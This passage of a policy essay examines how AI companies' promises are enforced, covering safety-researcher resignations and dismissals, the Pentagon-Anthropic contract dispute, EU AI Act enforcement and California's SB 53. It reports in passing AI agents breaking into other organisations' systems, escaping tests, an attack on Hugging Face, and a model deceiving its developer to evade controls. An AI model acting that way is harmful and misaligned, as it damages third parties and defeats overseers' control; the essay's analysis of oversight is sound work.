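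None of this restored the computing power. People left a few at a time, each for their own reasons, and the company carried on, as Bruges did when it lost a few German merchants. When OpenAI disbanded the team, it also removed the only group with a direct interest in claiming the computing power it had promised.

The departures did hurt OpenAI, because Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI safety staff had founded. A competitor that hires unhappy researchers has the same role as the scholarly society in Cumming's study. But unlike a new journal, it may add to the danger that made people leave, because it is another company competing to build AI.

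Few outsiders knew that leaving could also cost employees money. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the restriction.

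Such terms do more damage than an ordinary obstacle to quitting. Employees who spoke out after leaving risked losing the money they could keep by staying quiet, so the people who knew most about a broken promise had the strongest reason to say nothing. Outsiders would then see resignations without explanations and could easily mistake them for ordinary career moves.

### The departures of 2026

By the summer of 2026 far more employees were willing to speak. In July, 1,224 people at the leading AI companies published a letter on slowing down AI development, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter later reached 1,386 signatures. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, who signed it, guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all staff at such companies.

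The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a deliberate pace. Fortune (2026) noted that the wording was careful and slightly vague. The signatories did not threaten to leave, and the companies could endorse the letter because it required nothing of them. But worried employees could see from it how many colleagues agreed with them, which they would need to know before making any later threat to leave.

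On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could cause human extinction. Researchers had quit with similar warnings before, but this time senior people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days that followed. By 12 September Amodei had called for a slowdown, and both he and Altman had promised to let outside evaluators see more.

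Coxon gave up a well-paid job to say this, which made it easier to believe that he meant it. It is unclear how much of the rest he caused, because public concern was already rising over the Hugging Face hack. METR had published a detailed report on the hack in late August.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon resigned. He explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. A move like his gives an outside organisation an insider's knowledge, which it can use to check companies. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit in early October. He wrote in an essay, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026), that the company was not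 taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

The company can also end the relationship. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in simultaneous meetings. All three had been pressing it to keep its models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor what the models were doing.

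OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, and denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026)). The company told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

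The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. Wang says that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

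*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about the secret design of OpenAI's latest model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had worked on the METR investigation, and found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him. Greenblatt denies being the source. Korbak calls such messages basic security practice, while OpenAI says that it hadn't approved the app and that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

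Outsiders can't settle this. A company has a real interest in protecting its designs, and self-deleting messages make leaks harder to investigate. It may also have legitimate reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case. But OpenAI gave the three no written explanation, and the reasons they report differed from person to person. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that this made the stated reasons look like pretexts.

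Whichever account is true, the effect on the remaining staff depends on what they believe. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. OpenAI says it welcomes both, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would say so in either case. The three asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would be more informative than OpenAI's statement, because employees could hold the company to them and a company that wanted the freedom to punish such contacts would be reluctant to publish them.

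They had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut METR off, but that did not happen, at least at first. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which people from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

The company was like a ruler who had expelled three merchants and given a reason that the others couldn't check. Wang urged her former colleagues to take a stand, but they made no collective threat like the one in 2023. Perhaps many believed the company. Those who didn't would have had to risk their jobs without knowing who would join them.

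### Should the people who worry most leave?

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to researchers at the leading companies. Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He also warns, from his own experience, that people find reasons to believe whatever lets them continue work they love.

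Bengio offers departing staff somewhere to go. He founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He is therefore recruiting staff as well as advising them, though he says so openly. The money could support a good number of researchers, but not a walkout on the scale of 2023. Split among 600 people, $200 million would be a one-time sum of about $333,000 each, leaving nothing for computers.

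Bengio concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. Events at OpenAI that autumn support him on this. In the week when the dismissals became public, the company scrapped the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns in testing, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*. People who had already resigned couldn't have tested it. (The company was also under heavy public pressure at the time, some of which came from people who had left.)

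Wiblin favours objecting loudly from inside the company, and sometimes resigning publicly. He thinks this works partly because companies fear that their staff will come to see the company as the bad guy, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. If so, employees who complain get some of their influence from others who might quit. The danger, going by Schoppa's argument, is that the loudest critics leave one by one and the company replaces them with people who worry less.

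A departure does more harm when fewer people are left who could notice a broken promise. Suppose five people in a company each have a one-in-five chance of catching a given breach and telling someone who can act on it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With four people it is 59%, with three 49%, with two 36% and with one 20%. The first departure lowers the chance by 8 percentage points and the last by 20. The promise in the earlier example needed a detection chance of about 37%, so it would survive the first two departures and fail at the third.

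However, a resignation can tell the public something it would not otherwise learn. Coxon and Robinson both explained why they were leaving, and others in their companies could still see what was happening. A safety researcher who leaves without saying anything, or signs away the right to speak, removes a check and informs nobody. Changes of role can have the same result. *Obsolete* reports that in July 2024 OpenAI moved the head of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, to other work without announcing it. His successor also stepped down quietly, and the public found out weeks later from the successor's LinkedIn page.

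The events of 2026 also show how much public resignations can depend on people who stay. METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI gave it access and employees such as Korbak helped it understand the records. Coxon said METR's report shocked him, and he resigned days after reading it. If all of OpenAI's worried researchers had left in the spring, the report might have contained much less.

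So Bengio's advice seems right for someone whose warnings the company ignores and whose colleagues could still spot a breach, especially if she can speak freely or move to an organisation like METR. It is much weaker for the only person left on a team who reads the test results. The larger group in between has an option that Bengio doesn't discuss, which is to sign a pledge to resign together if their company breaks a specific promise, such as releasing a model without an agreed outside test. The pledge would take effect only once half the research staff had signed. Nobody would risk leaving alone, and the company would know before deciding on a breach that it could lose at least half its research staff. The employees would still need an employer able to take them, as Microsoft was in 2023, and a promise clear enough for them to agree on whether the company had broken it.

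They may not have long to arrange this, because AI companies are trying to automate the research that their employees do. A merchant had little power over a city that his absence barely affected. Similarly, a company whose models could replace all its researchers, which is one of the tests in Anthropic's threshold, could keep operating if its whole research staff left.

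## The Pentagon's assurances to Anthropic

In the cases so far, AI companies made the promises. In the winter of 2025–26, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, promised Anthropic that it would use Claude only for lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted two purposes excluded in writing. When Anthropic refused to drop that demand, the government tried to cut it off from all federal business.

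### The contract and the disputed clause

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California writes in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the usage policy allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. In July 2025, with those limits in force, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

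That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded drafts from December to early March. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which must have left Michael little room to negotiate.

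In one email, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use. The law binds the Pentagon whether or not it promises anything, but Anthropic generally couldn't sue over illegal surveillance of someone else, so for Anthropic the clause was a pledge.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument is that the president and Congress, who decide what the military may do, are elected and Anthropic is not. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. If every supplier could exclude certain uses of its products, the rules of war would depend partly on suppliers' terms of service.

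The scope of the exclusions is also unclear. If a warship has to fire at incoming aircraft within seconds, whether that counts as lethal autonomous warfare depends on how the term is defined, and the captain has no time to ask Anthropic. Yet Michael stated in court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the Pentagon would have to contact the company in real time for an exception.

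Anthropic replied in March that it had never wanted a part in operational decisions and that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use. But according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon had become nervous after an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that the company did not object to that use.

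Michael also argued that a supplier able to change its model is a risk. He first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off mid-operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't do either. A deployed model is static, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. By May, government lawyers had shifted to warning that Anthropic might train hidden limits into a future model and that the tests might miss them, according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*.

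This version is more reasonable, because nobody can fully inspect a large AI model. The government also had an example of unwanted refusals from 2025, when Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Any danger from hidden limits is therefore a reason to test every supplier's models more rigorously.

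### Anthropic's case

Part of Anthropic's case was that Claude was too unreliable to make lethal decisions, even if the people using it could be trusted to act honourably.

On surveillance, Anthropic objected that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, American agencies have bought location records from data brokers without a warrant. A human analyst can read only a few such records, while an AI model could assemble them into profiles of millions of people. Much of this might well be lawful, so allowing "all lawful uses" would rule out little of what worried Anthropic.

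The law can also change. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it is a department policy that the department can rewrite. Government lawyers can reinterpret a statute in a classified opinion. A supplier that has agreed to all lawful uses has also agreed to any uses that these changes make lawful.

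Anthropic also can't see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. A written exclusion would still have given Anthropic something to enforce if a leak or an investigation revealed a breach. Under the Pentagon's clause, even a published account of mass surveillance would give Anthropic no claim as long as the surveillance was legal.

The Pentagon's refusal to accept the exclusions doesn't show that it planned either use. The exclusions would have restricted it little if it had no such plans, but it could still have objected to letting suppliers write the limits, because the next supplier might want many more.

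### Other suppliers were available

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but added that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported "safety layer" as "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo, which he had written on a bad day. Under Hegseth's January order, companies wanting new AI work from the Pentagon were supposed to accept the lawful-use clause, whatever the safety layer contained.

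Anthropic's position was weaker because the Pentagon could turn to rival developers and so had less to lose if Anthropic left. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two exclusions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or settle for worse models. Some of the rivals' staff would have liked that; employees of OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity, in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). But an agreement between the companies might have counted as an illegal boycott.

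Anthropic was harder to replace than Hegseth implied, and the government was eager to use its models, though not on Anthropic's terms. Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. On 4 March, the day after the Pentagon formally labelled the company a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

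### The price of walking away

A supplier and a customer who can't agree normally part ways, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth instead gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflict, because they treat Anthropic as both dangerous and indispensable.

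Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Anthropic promised to go to court and said that no punishment would change its position.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. The company estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Even if "several billion" meant only two billion, the penalty for leaving would be 20 times the most Anthropic could have earned from the agreement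 in a year.

The Pentagon issued its designation under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The courts reached opposite results.

| | California trial court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which covers risks from "an adversary" | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation |
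| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No, it had openly insisted on contract terms | Yes, it trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The designation and the wider bans were unlawful | The designation stands |

The appeals judges split 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that motive didn't matter. The majority thought the law was about what a supplier does to a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas also thought it reasonable to worry that if a company was willing to enforce its contract terms through training, a defence system might fail to engage when needed.

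Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that, on the majority's reading, a contractor can agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took key parts of its interpretation from a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it meant.

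The majority's reading reasonably fits the word "manipulate" on its own, but it is too broad. All the leading AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so the secretary could apply the label to almost any of them and would in practice choose whom to punish. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out that the Pentagon also had a milder option, which was to wind the relationship down through ordinary procurement.

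The two rulings leave Anthropic roughly where interim decisions had left it in April. The Pentagon can't buy Claude and contractors can't use it on Pentagon work, but other agencies may use it and contractors may use it elsewhere. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, if necessary with all its judges. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court still hadn't decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because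 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### When leaving costs more than staying

The condition for a credible promise assumed that a weaker party leaves once it catches a breach. A penalty for leaving undermines that assumption.

Suppose a supplier earns 5 a year from a government contract, then discovers that the government has broken its word. Staying would now do the supplier harm worth 8 a year through lost reputation and unhappy staff. Staying is therefore worth −3 and leaving is worth 0, so it leaves. If the government can impose a penalty of 4 a year on suppliers that leave, leaving is worth −4 and the supplier stays. The government can then break its promise openly without losing the supplier.

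Secrecy and good substitutes make this worse, because their effects multiply. In the earlier example, the dominant party lost 54 from a breach if the weaker party always noticed it and always left. If the weaker party instead notices three breaches in ten, and dares to leave over one in five of those, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × 54, or about 3.2, compared with a gain of 20 from the breach. If the dominant party also has a good substitute, the expected loss falls to about 1.

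Anthropic refused despite the threat, but it has unusually strong views and plenty of other customers. The courts also blocked much of the penalty, and government lawyers could point to reports that Anthropic's revenue was still growing in the spring. But Anthropic was refusing new terms, which is easier than leaving years later over a breach it can only partly prove. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company, and trade associations told her that their members feared the same treatment.

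Suppliers that object to the terms drop out or learn to keep quiet, so the Pentagon ends up with the ones least likely to complain about misuse.

### A voluntary scheme backed by export controls

The government has other ways to put pressure on AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

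Calling a scheme voluntary assures companies that they can say no without suffering for it. But a company deciding whether to take part now knows that officials can take a finished model off the market. Giving the government early access may be only a small burden, since it can test the model while the company finishes its own checks. A forced withdrawal interrupts service to paying customers, and nobody could have known in advance that this one would last only 19 days.

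However, one withdrawal does not amount to a licensing system. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, and the government might have used them against these models whatever Anthropic thought of the framework. A true licensing law would make releasing a model without permission illegal in itself, and the June order doesn't go that far.

"Licensing" describes the pressure on companies fairly well, but it is a poor description of the law. In one respect the companies would be better off with an actual licensing statute, which would normally come with published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

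This secrecy also weakens the best defence of the arrangement, which is that companies keep their safety pledges more faithfully if the government can hurt them. That works when the government punishes dangerous conduct. If nobody outside the government knows the criteria, companies can't tell whether they will be punished for a dangerous model or for annoying the president, and they may find it safer to avoid annoying him. Anthropic signed the September accord, another voluntary arrangement, four days after it lost in the appeals court.

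### Checks on secret uses

Neither Anthropic nor the public can see classified work, so checking it requires someone who has a security clearance and some independence from the Pentagon's leaders.

Inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse within government departments, come closest to being able to check the Pentagon's assurances. They can read classified files, and Claude Gov already records a risk score for prompts, which Anthropic can't see but inspectors could use to choose which prompts to read. Mass surveillance would presumably involve a lot of prompts, so even a small sample would probably catch it. If a forbidden programme produced 50 high-scoring prompts a year and an inspector read a random 5% of all such prompts, the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, though the inspector would still have to recognise it. A single autonomous strike would be much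 easier to miss.

The weak point of the Pentagon's inspector general is independence. The defence secretary can legally stop the inspector general from investigating sensitive operations or intelligence matters, though the secretary has to tell Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

Congressional committees can also hear classified evidence, and they control the Pentagon's money. Their record in this dispute isn't encouraging. One of the two laws required Hegseth to tell them which milder measures he had considered before designating Anthropic. Lin found that he sent six identical notices that left this out, and the committees apparently did not ask for it. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating with the company.

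Congress could do more by legislating. If it banned the two uses, elected lawmakers would have set the limits, as the Pentagon wants, and "all lawful uses" would exclude those uses, as Anthropic wants. Congress could also protect suppliers that leave rather than accept the government's terms. A draft of next year's defence bill would prohibit the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

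A contract clause is a weaker substitute. It could let a cleared auditor examine the logs and tell Anthropic only whether the Pentagon had complied, and it could set damages in advance. But the government can object that a lawsuit would reveal state secrets. In a 2011 dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when secrecy prevents judges from resolving a contract claim, they should grant neither side a remedy. That outcome would favor the Pentagon because it would already have used the model.

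The remaining option is to build the limits into Claude, which already refuses to help make biological weapons. This requires no inspector, but Claude often can't determine a task's purpose from the request. Matching two lists of phone numbers looks much the same whether the numbers belong to foreign spies or American protesters, and a user can split a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic would also need the Pentagon's agreement, because under the September ruling, training Claude to refuse military tasks can itself make the company a supply-chain risk.

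## Binding rules for companies that can leave

A law, unlike a pledge, can penalize a company that never agreed to the penalty. But the company can still avoid the law by withholding its product from the places that regulate it, moving its offices, or persuading legislators to postpone the rules. The European Union and California now regulate the most capable AI models, and companies have used or considered each of these options.

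### Europe's duties and the voluntary code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for general-purpose models, the versatile kind behind products such as ChatGPT. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review. The duties have applied since August 2025 and cover models offered in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

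The Act does not specify what a good risk assessment looks like. Independent experts filled in the details in a code of practice published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it. According to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, Meta complained that Europe had chosen "the wrong path" and that the code would hold back innovation.

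Refusing to sign the code has had few measurable consequences for Meta. Companies that don't sign have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. They may also get more requests for information and for access to their models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They lose some legal certainty, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted. They may also miss out on a lower fine, because the Commission has to take commitments under the code into account when it sets one.

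These penalties are mild, but they don't need to be harsh. A signatory may withdraw from the code at any time but would still have every duty in the Act, whereas a company that leaves the White House accord has no such duties left.

### The first four months of enforcement

For the first year, nobody could fine a model provider for ignoring these rules. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and they apply wherever a company is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models that were already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

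The Commission can now demand documents and test a model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for withholding information or refusing access to its model. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, if a company offers during talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding in a single decision, without a new statute.

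The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th.) It asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring, and sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

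In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and on 6 November it sent more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission still didn't know how many incidents there had been or which had affected Europe, and it had learned of some from the press. Virkkunen also said that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

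By early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it had only sent requests for information.

The companies have a reasonable defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and several of the incidents happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a different argument, that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. A court may have to settle this. If the companies win, the Act would protect Europeans much less from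 the more capable models that developers keep to themselves than from the models on sale.

The AI Office is also understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office must consider Washington's reaction as well. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay a very big price. An American developer may not need to threaten to leave Europe if the US government will threaten tariffs on its behalf.

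### Threats to leave Europe, and real absences

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company stayed and later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Companies have withheld AI products from Europe, however, usually for a few months.

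| Product | What the company did | Main legal worry | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI blocked users in Italy after an order from the privacy regulator | Privacy | It returned after about four weeks, with changes |
| Google Bard, 2023 | Google left out the EU when it released Bard in some 180 countries | Privacy | It arrived two months later |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Apple held it back from iPhones in the EU | Competition law | It arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the American release |
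| Meta's Llama models that process images, 2024–25 | Meta's licence excluded developers based in the EU | Unpredictable regulation, especially of training data | The licence for the next generation, Llama 4, had a similar exclusion |

The AI Act's safety duties were not the main reason for any of these absences, and no leading developer appears to have left Europe because of them. The Llama case comes closest to a real exit, but Meta lost no sales by excluding Europeans because it gave those models away.

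Lobbying has worked better than leaving. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone large parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a delay itself, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The resulting amendment, which took effect in July 2026, moved the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Employers and banks therefore got 16 more months, but the developers of the most dangerous models got no extra time. The duties for general-purpose models kept their dates, and the amendment even expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, as Orrick's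 *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

### When a threat to leave is credible

A company gains by leaving a market if following the rules there costs more than it earns there. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year in a large market and 5 in a small one, and the required tests and paperwork cost 8. If the rules apply only in the small market, the developer leaves it. It would stay in the large market under the same rules, because it would still keep 92 there. If the small market accepts the same tests and paperwork as the large one, the developer pays the 8 once, earns 105 before that cost, and stays in both. A small country can therefore regulate a powerful company with less risk of driving it out by copying a large neighbour's rules than by inventing its own.

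In 2023, Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay for news. Meta responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram there, as it had threatened to do. The threat was credible because news brought Meta little money.

A company has more reason to leave Europe if a rule also reduces its sales elsewhere. If it had to delay a model everywhere until European officials were satisfied, it could lose far more than it earns in Europe. But a company can usually release the model elsewhere first and bring it to Europe later, as Google and Apple did. It then keeps most of its income, and Europeans get the product late.

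A company's departure from Europe also protects Europeans less than it seems to. An AI agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a hospital in Lyon whether or not its developer sells anything in France. If the developer left, the regulator would lose its power over it, but Europeans would still be at risk.

### How California enforces a company's own promises

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. Its most demanding duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

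SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to follow it, but the law doesn't set a safety standard. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

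Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the company then skips the test. Before 2026, this would only have been a broken pledge, but now it is a violation. Falsely stating on the company's website that the test took place would be a second violation. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission in a deception case, the attorney general doesn't have to show that the statement mattered to customers.

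Someone still has to discover violations before the law can be enforced. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the law doesn't protect reports to private evaluators such as METR, so it might not have helped the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, even if their account is entirely right.

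The duty to report incidents has gaps too. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so reporting it would have been required only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The European code is broader and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

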